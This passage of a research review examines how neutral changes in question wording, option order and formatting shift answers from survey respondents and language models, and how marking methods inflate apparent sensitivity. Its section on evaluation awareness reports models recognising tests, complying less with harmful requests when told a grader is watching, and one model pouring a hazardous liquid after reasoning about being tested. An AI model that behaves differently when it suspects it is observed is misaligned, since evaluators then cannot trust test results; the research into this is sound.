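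People tend to favour the first options in a list they read and the last options in a list they hear. Psychologists explain both tendencies by *satisficing*, or settling for an answer that is good enough. A satisficing respondent looks for reasons to accept whichever option is in mind and stops once one seems acceptable. People reading a list start this search at the top. When people hear the options over the telephone, each new option interrupts their thinking about the one before, so the last gets the most attention.

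Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, measured how the order of answers affects responses to spoken questions. They used all 548 suitable experiments from Gallup's telephone polls between 1995 and 2000, with an average of 853 people in each. Every question offered two answers, and a random half of the people heard them in reverse order. On average, an answer gained 2.19 percentage points when it came last instead of first, enough to move it from 49% to about 51%.

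Because nobody picked these experiments for their results, they are a better guide to ordinary questions than the famous cases. They also show how much of the variation is noise. With 853 people, a difference has to reach nearly 7 points to be significant, and if order never mattered, about 2.5% of the experiments would still reach that threshold in each direction. In fact, 1.8% significantly favoured the first answer, which is no more than chance would produce, but 19.2% favoured the last, nearly eight times the rate expected by chance.

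The shift was larger when the question was hard to follow, when the answers were whole sentences, and when many other questions had come before. Phrasing also mattered. When a question begins "Which of the following", people tend to wait until they have heard every answer, which favours the last one. With "How do you feel about President Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?", they can make up their minds after the first sentence, and the effect is weaker. Kalton and Schuman report shifts of only about 2%, slightly towards the first answer, for four simple questions that interviewers read aloud.

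### Questions with a right answer

The way a question is asked can change people's answers even about household income, which has a true value, though opinions may not. Kalton and Schuman describe telephone interviews in which interviewers asked some people whether their income was "more than $5,000", then named higher amounts until they said no. Interviewers started at $25,000 with others and named lower amounts until they said yes. In the first group, 37.5% reported an income of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% in the second. If the groups were alike, at least a quarter of these people would have given a different answer in the other version, and one of their two answers would have been false.

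People can also infer what is normal from the list of possible answers. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment in which two groups reported their daily television viewing on different scales. On the lower scale, the first option was half an hour or less and the last was over two and a half hours. On the higher scale, the first option was two and a half hours or less and the last was over four and a half. People given the lower scale were less likely to report watching more than two and a half hours. Few people keep a record of their viewing, so most have to estimate, and they appear to use the scale to judge how much an ordinary viewer watches.

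In other cases, people have trouble remembering. In an American crime survey, a random half of the adults answered questions about crime and the police before saying whether they had been victims. They reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes than the other half. Making a question longer can also help. When interviewers asked about health problems over the past year, people reported more of them if the question began with two sentences that added no content. The researchers suggested that the longer question gave people time to think and made it seem more important. The extra sentences are close to a neutral change as defined in the first section, but they probably made the answers more accurate.

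In an exam, someone who knows the answer can recognise it wherever it appears, so shuffling the options should matter mainly when people guess. Suppose a student knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the other 40, always picking one of the two middle options out of four. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, she should get 10 of her guesses right and score 70. If a shuffle happens to put 30 of those 40 correct answers in the middle, she should score 75. Her knowledge hasn't changed, and only her results on the questions she guessed are different. Someone who favours the top of the list would gain and lose marks in the same way, although people have more reason to read every option in an exam than in a survey.

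### Misspellings, small changes and layout

Jumbled spelling leaves comprehension largely intact but slows people down. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tested a claim that had spread on the internet, that people can read a sentence easily whatever the order of the letters inside its words. *jumbled letters*, a blog post about the experiment, gives these reading speeds:

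| Where the letters were out of order | Words per minute | Slower by |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 255 | |
| In the middle of words | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | 189 | 26% |
| At the start | 163 | 36% |

The readers did fairly well on questions about what they had read, though some mentioned words they had not recognised. A researcher at Cambridge's MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit points out that people often don't notice when the inner letters of a word are rearranged. The start of a word matters more, and Pagán, Blythe and Liversedge (2020) cite earlier studies of adults in which swapping the first letters disrupted reading the most. Typos that replace letters with wrong ones also make reading harder than typos that only reorder the right ones.

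Many believe that people ignore typing mistakes, and Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, treat it as known that typos don't change people's answers to surveys. Rayner and colleagues' experiment makes that plausible, but it measured speed and comprehension, and a reader who understands a passage may still answer an opinion question differently when it is full of mistakes. Comparing answers would also miss the extra effort the experiment found, since two groups could give identical answers while one of them worked a third harder to read the question.

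Some small wording changes also have little effect. Kalton and Schuman found that "Do you favour or oppose X?" usually gets much the same answers as "Do you favour X?", but that stating a rival policy often changes them a good deal. Frankovic writes that CBS News and *The New York Times* had recently tried different versions of candidates' names, such as "Rudolph" and "Rudy" Giuliani, and found no difference. She regards gaps of ten points or more as the exception.

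Much less of this research concerns layout. Kalton and Schuman deal mainly with interviews, where the respondent hears the question and never sees its punctuation, spacing or option labels. They acknowledge that the arrangement of a printed form and even the colour of its ink may affect answers. But the survey results about verbs and earlier questions are little help in predicting what people do when "(A)" becomes "[A]". The reading experiments suggest that the effect would be small, since people cope with much greater disruption to text, but those experiments tested reading rather than answering survey questions.

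### Facts, opinions and effort

Some evidence suggests that the form of a question affects people's answers less when they are asked about facts or settled opinions than about matters they have never considered. When interviewers asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have known about, 30% of people gave an opinion, but no more than 10% did when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer. At least a fifth of the sample would therefore have given an opinion or not depending on the form of the question. *Web survey experiments on fully balanced, minimally balanced and unbalanced rating scales* cites research by Hedges in which the format of questions about health affected older people less than younger ones, perhaps because the older people had already thought about their health.

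The way a question is asked can change people's answers about both facts and opinions, even on a subject as familiar as abortion. Answers about abortion moved by 10 to 21 points in most of Stark and colleagues' samples, and people with more education were no less affected. Answers about income, which is a matter of fact, moved by 26 points.

More of the results fit the idea that the effect of a question's form depends on how much people have to work out on the spot. Someone who settles for an acceptable option they hear, or estimates a year's income from a series of yes-or-no questions, is building an answer from whatever is at hand, including the form of the question, while someone who knows today's date doesn't need to. People also respond when the form gives them something new to consider, such as fairness between rivals or the value of freedom, and in these cases careful thought may make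 the effect larger. Swapping labels or separators doesn't give people anything new to consider or more to work out, at least if they already know the answer, so the large survey effects are weak evidence that people would be sensitive to such changes.

### What a comparison of groups hides

A split-ballot experiment shows how far the average answer moved, but sets only loose limits on how many people would change their answers. In Rugg's experiment, 75% opposed the speeches under one wording and 54% under the other. If everyone had answered both questions, at least 21% would have changed sides, and as many as 71% could have, with most of the changes cancelling out. For a typical Gallup question, the limits are almost useless. If an answer gets 49% when it comes first and 51% when it comes last, anywhere from 2% to 100% of people might answer differently in the two orders.

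Holbrook and colleagues' average of 2.19 points can hide changes in another way, because shifts towards the first answer in some questions offset shifts towards the last answer in others. Comparing a model's total scores can hide changes in the same way.

Comparing the answers to two forms of a question also doesn't show which form is better. Kalton and Schuman stress that split-ballot experiments on opinions test consistency, because there is usually no outside record of a person's opinion to check against. Experienced analysts therefore rely less on the level of support for a policy than on differences between groups, assuming that the form shifts everyone's answers about equally. Stark and colleagues found strong support for that assumption in their data, but it sometimes fails. In one experiment on what people value in a job, men chose pay and advancement more often than women did when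 respondents picked from a list, but not when they answered in their own words.

The obvious remedy is to question the same person more than once. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, compared such designs with the usual ones by running six classic political experiments on 13,163 American adults. They found that measuring people's views before and after a change gives much more precise estimates, and concluded that repeated measures are better for most survey experiments. But neutral changes to a question's form are hard to test this way, because people may repeat the answer they remember giving or guess what the researcher is after. A long gap between the two questions helps with memory, but it also gives people time to change their minds for unrelated reasons. To separate those changes from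 the effect of the form, researchers would need another group that answers the identical question twice.

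## How researchers decide that a change leaves the meaning alone

Researchers must decide which changes are neutral before they can measure how sensitive a model is to them. If rewording a question slightly changes its meaning, a model may be right to change its answer, and over-invariant if it doesn't. The survey experiments with "forbid" and "not allow" show how easy it is to misjudge whether a change is neutral.

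Researchers use five tests to decide whether a change preserves meaning, often without naming them. They can limit how they construct the new version, follow a linguistic rule, ask judges whether the two versions match, check whether people react to the change, or ask whether it affects anything the evaluation should measure. A change that passes one test may fail another.

### Construction: changing only the layout

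Sclar and colleagues avoid most arguments about meaning by leaving the words alone. They wrote a grammar, or set of rules, for generating prompt templates, and checked that it could reproduce the formats of more than 100 existing tasks. One template it covers is:

`Passage: <text> || Answer: <text>`

This template has two fields, with the descriptors "Passage" and "Answer", joined by a pair of vertical bars. The grammar can change the capital letters in the descriptors, the separators that follow them, or the characters that join the fields. Changes of this kind could produce:

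- `PASSAGE: <text> || ANSWER: <text>`
- `Passage - <text> || Answer - <text>`
- `Passage: <text>, Answer: <text>`

Sclar and colleagues count two templates as equivalent if the same rules produce them, they use the same descriptors, and their parts are also equivalent. They deliberately excluded synonyms, so replacing "Passage" with "Text" would break this rule. If the original uses the same separator twice, both copies have to change together. If the option labels change from letters to Roman numerals, the instructions change to match, so that they don't refer to an option "A" that no longer exists.

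The grammar also excludes layouts that people are unlikely to write, such as one with a line break after each descriptor but none between the fields. That layout would mean the same as the others, but Sclar and colleagues exclude it because they want to know how models handle formats that an ordinary user might choose.

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) takes a similar approach to multiple-choice questions about images. It describes 48 formats that differ in the option labels, the character after each label and the separator between options. It controls for option order separately.

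Construction needs no judges, and anyone can check the result, but it fails when layout carries meaning. If the descriptors "English" and "Polish" in a translation template are put in lower case, a reader could take "polish" as an instruction to improve the text. Indentation affects what a Python program does, so a rule that altered spacing inside the inserted text could break the program. Sclar and colleagues' grammar leaves inserted text alone. Its larger limitation is that it covers only layout, while much of the variation between users is in their choice of words.

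### Linguistic rules: keeping the truth conditions

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) let the words change but try to preserve the truth conditions, which are the circumstances in which a sentence would be true. A question is neither true nor false, but the idea extends to questions. Two questions match if the same answers are correct for both, whatever the facts are.

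They made two kinds of change. For the first, a language model replaced words with synonyms, under instructions to preserve the meaning and any specialist terms. For the second, a program analysed the grammar of each sentence and picked a suitable transformation, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. A language model then applied it to the main clause only.

One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who proposed that some motives matter more for survival than others. The question asks which approach expresses this idea. The synonyms changed the options as follows:

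| Original | With synonyms |
|---|---|
| Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
| Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| Hierarchy of needs | Ladder of necessities |

The correct answer is the last one, but the new version replaces "hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, with "ladder of necessities", which isn't the name of anything. A student who had memorised the name would find the new version harder, though one who had understood the theory could still work it out. The instruction to keep specialist terms evidently didn't work here. Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms lowered scores more than grammatical changes did, and conclude that models rely heavily on surface wording. If many of their rewrites resemble this one, part of the drop came from rewriting that made the questions harder.

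Grammatical rules have exceptions too. "Every student read one book" can mean that each student read a different book, whereas "One book was read by every student" suggests that they all read the same one. Even a rule without exceptions would not be enough, because a speaker's choice between two equivalent descriptions, such as "half full" and "half empty", can give the listener information.

### Judges: asking whether two versions match

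Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied the instructions given to language models that grade other models' answers. They had a model write four new versions of each instruction, and human reviewers checked that the intended task was still the same. Three other models then rated how similar the versions were, with average ratings between 79% and 84%.

Subasic and colleagues also used an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity was 0.93, well above the commonly used threshold of 0.80, although the versions had fairly few words in common. Finally, three people rated each pair on whether both versions required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

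That is a high score, but the wordings can still differ in meaning. One instruction has the judge decide whether a reply is "understandable", and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Someone who understood a tangled reply only on the third reading could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second. Subasic and colleagues regard the two as having the same content but acknowledge that the longer wording may imply a higher standard. If it does, a judge that becomes stricter when given that wording is following its instructions.

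Pairs with higher embedding similarity did not get more consistent grades (the correlation was −0.11). Subasic and colleagues take this as evidence that models react to superficial wording. Another possible explanation is that embeddings miss the small differences in meaning that matter for grading. The data are not enough to decide between these explanations, partly because most similarities fell between 0.92 and 0.95, a range too narrow to show much of a correlation.

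*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter procedure. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts in which a person or animal faces little risk while an object faces more serious damage. In one, rain starts to fall on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour, and the model must choose which to move under an awning first.

To test whether the results depended on wording, the researchers had a model rewrite every prompt. Each rewrite had to keep the facts, the numbers and the order of the two possible actions, and could not add hazards or moral rules. Two other models then independently checked that each rewrite kept the original's meaning and constraints, was in natural English and changed the wording. The researchers discarded any rewrite that either model rejected on any point, leaving 262 of the 285.

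Li, Chen and colleagues read 50 of the surviving rewrites and found no changes in meaning. If they chose those 50 at random, the result is still compatible with faults in up to about 6% of the survivors, or 15 rewrites. Such a checklist can also miss changes in the order in which things are mentioned. In their published example, the original mentions the spaniel before the painting and the rewrite mentions the painting first, although the two actions stay in the same order. The meaning is the same, but if a model had changed its choice, nobody could have told whether the new words or the new order caused it.

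Model judges can also be too lenient. Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, rewrote questions about values, such as whether honesty matters more than politeness, in nine styles. They asked the model GPT-4.1 to rate from 0 to 5 how well each version kept the original intent, and then had the same model answer all the versions and compare its answers with those to the originals:

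| Style of question | Similarity of the questions | Similarity of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 5.00 | 3.39 |
| Encouraging a fast, intuitive reply | 4.94 | 3.11 |
| Polite | 4.89 | 3.50 |
| Technical jargon | 4.28 | 3.11 |

Encouraging a quick, intuitive reply changes the kind of answer a question calls for, so a score of 4.94 looks too high. Sotic and Kamps warn about using one model both to answer and to judge. They also report no reruns of the original questions, and two answers to the same question about values might well have scored below 5.

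### Human behaviour, and why it can be circular

Researchers can also give both versions to people and compare what they do. Subasic and colleagues had ten annotators grade answers using the reworded instructions. The annotators' agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Subasic and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which annotators confirmed that reworded guidelines described the same task but applied them less consistently, with agreement falling from 0.81 to 0.72.

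Counting a change as neutral only when people ignore it is reasonable for comparing one model with another. It is circular if the aim is to find out whether models are more sensitive than people, because people then ignore every neutral change by definition, and a model can at best match them.

Researchers need to decide which changes are neutral before they look at anyone's answers, using some test other than whether people react. Suppose they try ten changes. People react to four of them, and a model reacts to three, one of which is among those four. The model is slightly less sensitive than people. But if the researchers discard the four changes that affected people, six remain, of which people react to none and the model to two. Now the model looks more brittle. Testing a new group of people wouldn't correct this, because they would probably ignore the same six changes.

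People's reactions are also an imperfect guide to whether a change affects the meaning. In the General Social Survey, reversing the list of desirable qualities in a child changed which ones people chose, although the question and the options were the same. People can also give the same answer to opposite questions if they are skimming and miss a "not".

### Purpose: what the evaluation should measure

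The psychologist Samuel Messick used the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for differences in scores that come from something other than the construct, meaning the ability, opinion or disposition a test is supposed to measure. For example, poor readers will lose marks on a mathematics test written in long, difficult sentences, even if their mathematics is good. By this standard, a change is neutral if it affects nothing that belongs to the construct.

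Let a model's score be *X* = *C* + *F* + *E*, where *C* is the part due to the construct, *F* is the effect of the form on that model and *E* is chance. If the three are independent, their variances add up:

Var(*X*) = Var(*C*) + Var(*F*) + Var(*E*)

Suppose that, across a group of models, *C* has a standard deviation of 10 points and *F* one of 5, and that chance is negligible. The form then accounts for a fifth of the variance (25 out of 125). But a format distorts comparisons only when it affects some models more than others. If it lowers every model's score by five points, *F* does not vary and the ranking stays the same.

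Whether a change is neutral can depend on what the question is meant to test. Replacing "hierarchy of needs" with "ladder of necessities" would do little harm in a test of whether someone understands Maslow's idea, but it would ruin a test of whether they know the term.

The purpose also matters when evaluators choose between multiple choice and free answers. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites research showing that models can exploit the set of options, and that success may sometimes mean picking the least incorrect one. For multiple-choice questions, *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares asking the model for a letter with measuring the probability it assigns to the text of each option. Someone interested only in knowledge might treat these methods as interchangeable, but a developer whose software needs the model to reply with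 a letter could not, because the model must also follow that format.

The weakness of this test is that evaluators often don't state the purpose precisely, or disagree about it. People can also abuse it. Someone whose model did badly on free answers could decide afterwards that the evaluation was only meant to measure whether the model recognises the right answer. Defining what the evaluation is meant to measure before running it makes this harder.

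### Hard cases

The table applies the tests to twelve common changes and names the test that does most to settle each one.

| Change | Neutral? | Deciding test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces or line breaks | Usually | Construction | They rarely carry meaning in a template, but they do in Python code. |
| Labels A–D become 1–4 | Usually | Construction | The labels are arbitrary if the instructions match. Numbers can be confusing if the answers are numbers too, as in "1. 4". |
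| Shuffled options | Usually | Construction | The same answers are available. But "all of the above" makes no sense at the top, and "both A and B" is wrong if A and B now stand for other answers. |
| Reversed rating scale | Usually | Construction | Each number needs a label, and the evaluator has to convert the scores. Otherwise a 5 could mean either "excellent" or "terrible". |
| Typos | Usually | Judges | Readers can normally work out the intended word. But "now" instead of "not" changes the meaning. |
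| Politeness | It depends | Purpose | "Please" doesn't change a sum. In a request for advice, the tone may show what kind of reply the user wants. |
| Hedged patient message | It depends | Linguistic rule | "I think I took two tablets" leaves doubt about the dose. "Sorry to bother you, but I took two tablets" doesn't. |
| A person's gender | It depends | Purpose | It is irrelevant to a broken finger, but not to whether a patient might be pregnant. |
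| Dialect | Usually | Judges | People who know both dialects can check. To "table" a proposal is to raise it in Britain and to postpone it in the United States. |
| Translation | It depends | Judges | A chemistry question can survive translation. "What number do I call in an emergency?" suggests a different country in Japanese than in Italian. |
| "Do you approve?" becomes "Do you oppose?" | No | Linguistic rule | Yes and no swap places, and someone with no opinion can say no to both. |
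| Multiple choice becomes free answer | Rarely | Purpose | It is possible to recognise an answer, or rule out the others, without being able to produce it. |

The linguistic rule can't decide every case. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the facts described, so the two versions have different truth conditions. Yet researchers often make this change to test whether a model treats men and women alike, and they expect the same answer. They are judging by the purpose of the question, for which they think gender shouldn't matter.

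Li, Chen and colleagues made this judgement systematically. They changed the breed of a dog, or the age or gender of a person, while keeping the event, the possible actions and the stated risk the same. Five reviewers assessed each scene without seeing any model's answers. At least four had to agree that the object faced the larger consequence and that no missing detail would change the comparison. Reviewers could still overlook a detail that matters, such as how well a very old dog copes with cold water.

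Researchers disagree about whether politeness affects meaning. Sotic and Kamps treat it as style that leaves the content of a question alone. In *PromptPrism*, Jeoung, Chen and colleagues (2025) sort the parts of a prompt into levels. They put separators and other markers under syntax, but they put emotional wording such as "You'd better be sure" under meaning, as a type of instruction. That is sensible for this example because the phrase adds a request to take care, while "please" adds no request. An evaluator who grouped both under "tone" would be mixing a change that leaves the meaning alone with one that alters it.

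Translation is difficult mainly because few people can check it. Sotic and Kamps used only the English versions of their prompts because they lacked a native speaker's understanding of the other languages and thought machine translation might introduce ambiguity. They also note that a good answer may need to keep the same facts across languages but adapt its style to the culture.

### Formats that suggest a test

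A change can keep the meaning of every word and still be evidence that the prompt comes from an evaluation. Four lettered options, for example, suggest a test because users seldom include them in chatbot prompts. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*, which doesn't require consciousness.

In an early study with this kind of change, *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied how many items appeared in each prompt. When GPT-4 saw 20 items at a time instead of one, its answers made it look more agreeable, conscientious, extroverted and open, and less neurotic. The average shift was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.2 times the standard deviation among people.

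Showing a model more questions at once makes a personality test easier to recognise, even though the change seems neutral. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single item came from a personality survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items, which supports the idea that recognition caused the shift, rather than something else such as an effort to be consistent. Rewording all the items so that agreement indicated less of a trait roughly halved the shift, so a tendency to agree with statements can't explain all of it.

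Modern evaluations are still easy to tell apart from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that an automatic detector classified 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluation material as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. But tests and conversations differ in both format and content, so this comparison doesn't show which difference the detector relied on.

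To separate the two, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, combined two formats with two purposes. She took questions from standard benchmarks and real requests from chatbot users, rewrote some of the user requests as benchmark items, and added test items in a conversational style. She then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect tests in Llama 3.1 8B. One probe learned only from ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, as in earlier research. The other learned from all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as tests:

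| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User request rewritten as a benchmark item | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Test item in conversational style | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user request | 0% | 0% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the rigid format of benchmark questions. A formal, academic tone had almost no effect on it. The second probe seems to have found a signal for the purpose of a prompt. A simpler possible explanation is that it learned to detect the single collection of dialogues from which all the conversational test items came. In either case, a probe shows only what information is present inside the model, and the model may not use it.

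Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used the same four kinds of prompt but asked the models themselves to identify the tests. They measured success as the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real prompt, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on an ordinary set of transcripts and 0.508 once format no longer correlated with purpose. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. The best open model scored only 0.622 without that correlation, so much of the models' apparent awareness was sensitivity to format.

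Larger models may depend less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models, all far smaller than the leading ones, to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In models with around 12 billion, the share was about 60%, and the models more often recalled a known benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but a separate analysis of which words influenced the classification gave similar results. When an automatic editor removed test-like features from prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests, the models changed 48% of their classifications to real use.

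It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave the model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in the style of an exam and in the style of ordinary work. The exam style made its reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, with little or no consistent gain in accuracy. However, the researchers told the model to show its work in the exam prompts and asked only for the answer in the others, so it could have produced longer reasoning by following instructions, without recognising a test.

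Nayan and colleagues changed the situation described in the prompt but not the request. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of a set of harmful requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it described the situation as real. The first drop fits the idea that models behave better when observed, but both additions may have made the models more careful by suggesting that the answer mattered. Both also add new information, so neither is a neutral change.

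Recognising a test could bias a model's results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no real consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering models' internal signals of being tested changed their behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a study of open reasoning models in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested had little or no effect on their answers.

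*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, compares single replies with episodes in which the model keeps acting and receiving new camera images. In hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of the single replies and 6% of the longer episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it expressed suspicion and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, but obviously staged hazards may also be easier to avoid. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct in a simulated test, but decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

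Whether a test-like format is neutral depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The capital of Australia is the same in an exam as in a conversation, so a model that gives different answers is making a mistake. But a safety evaluation is usually meant to predict what a model will do in ordinary use. If a test-like layout makes the model more careful, it adds construct-irrelevant variance (score differences unrelated to what is being measured), even if every judge agrees that the request is the same.

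One remedy is to make evaluations look more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, signs of evaluation awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment evaluations as in real conversations, while the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Researchers can also vary the format and the purpose separately, as Devbunova did, which would show whether a model is reacting to the format or to being tested.

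## Experiments on language models: how much neutral changes move scores

Early experiments found that layout alone could change scores greatly. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues tested several models on 53 tasks, mostly sorting texts into categories, with one or five worked examples in each prompt. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 76 percentage points higher in one format than in another equivalent one. Most effects were much smaller, and the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points. Gaps of this size can still reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B won by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would win by at least two points in a different format. According to Kostić and colleagues, Mizrahi and colleagues reported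 in 2024 that rewording a task's instructions can also change which model ranks higher.

Testing more formats can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but never narrow it. If scores followed a bell curve, the expected gap would be about 3.1 standard deviations with ten formats and 4.1 with thirty. A large gap may therefore come from testing many formats, or from a single very bad one, and be a poor guide to how scores vary across the formats most people use.

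### One character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, made an even smaller change. Many tests begin with a few worked examples, and Su and colleagues changed only the character that separates one example from the next. They tried 30 characters, including a new line, a comma and a hash sign. These are the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

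| Model | Worst character | Best character | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7% (&) | 52.0% (new line) | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 80.2% (!) | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.5% (#) | 65.0% (!) | 23.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.8% (?) | 60.2% (!) | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% (?) | 78.6% (@) | 45.6 |

The question mark accounts for more than half of the variance in GPT-4o's scores, which makes the result less alarming than it looks. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all 30 characters, so it must have averaged about 70.6% over the other 29. The gaps also depend on the test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they ranged from 1.8 points for Qwen2.5 7B to 10.5 for Gemma 2 9B.

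Some of the models may have had trouble telling where one example ended and the next began. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the separator, Llama 3.1 70B's average score on a test of common sense rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. A person might also misread examples separated by question marks, so a few of the 30 characters may not count as neutral changes, but this problem doesn't arise with a hash sign or an ampersand.

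### When the marking is at fault

A model can get a low score because it answered badly or because the marking program failed to recognise a good answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the marking.

Evaluators have often marked answers in one of two ways. One is to have a program search the model's text for an answer in a fixed form, such as a letter in brackets. If the model writes "the third option" instead, the program marks it wrong. The other is to skip the written answer and count the option the model considers most probable as its choice. This can fail if the model would have begun with something else, such as "The correct answer is", because the probabilities of the letters at that point may not reliably predict which one it would eventually give.

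Hua and colleagues wrote 12 templates for each test and tried them on seven models. They compared the usual marking with a model judge, which saw the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched. On ARC-Challenge, the usual marking gave Gemma 2 scores between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points when the judge did the marking. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the lowest scores probably reflect the marking more than Gemma 2's knowledge of science.

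Rankings also became steadier. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the same four open models, which anyone can download. A value of 1 means both templates rank the models in the same order, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the value to 0.8.

| Test | Marked by option probabilities | Marked by a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
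| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Even with the judge, the ranking of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, was far from stable. The set has only 198 questions, so models with similar scores can easily swap places by chance.

Carefully written fixed rules can work well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the program could simplify expressions and recognise when two were equal, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. When Hua and colleagues used a different model as the judge on ARC-Challenge, the results barely changed, so they probably don't depend on the particular judge.

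This casts doubt on the size of the earlier effects. Sclar and colleagues mostly used option probabilities, and they found even larger gaps when they instead checked whether the model's text began with the right answer. The scores in the separator experiment also look too low. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 44% on ARC-Challenge there and Gemma 2 9B averaged 61%, but Hua and colleagues measured 83% and 90% for the same models using a model judge. The prompts differed as well as the marking, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed. Still, models that could answer most of the questions correctly were getting credit for far fewer, and the separators may partly have changed how often correct answers went uncredited.

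Such failures still matter to a developer whose software needs answers in a fixed format, but they don't show that the model's answers to the science questions have changed in substance.

### How much remains

Hua and colleagues also asked people to mark the answers to 50 questions from each test, under all 12 templates. They used Gemma 2 for the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1 mini for the others. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template:

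| Test | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |

Overall, the figure was 73%. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but the other 27% of questions went from right to wrong, or the reverse, at least once. On GPQA Diamond, nearly half did. A stable total score would hide these changes, and bad marking can't explain them because people did the marking.

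Twelve templates give a model many chances to slip, however. If it had a 97.4% chance of getting each question right whatever the template, it would get all 12 right on only 73% of questions. A fairer measure is how often two templates picked at random give different results. Fleiss' kappa, which Hua and colleagues report for each test, gives an estimate. If *κ* is the kappa and *p* is the share of answers that are right, the chance that two templates disagree on a question is

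(1 − *κ*) × 2*p*(1 − *p*).

On ARC-Challenge, *κ* was 0.77 and Gemma 2 got about 90% of answers right, so two templates would disagree on about 4% of questions. For all six tests together, *κ* was 0.81, so two templates would disagree on at most 9.5% of questions, the value the formula gives when *p* is one half.

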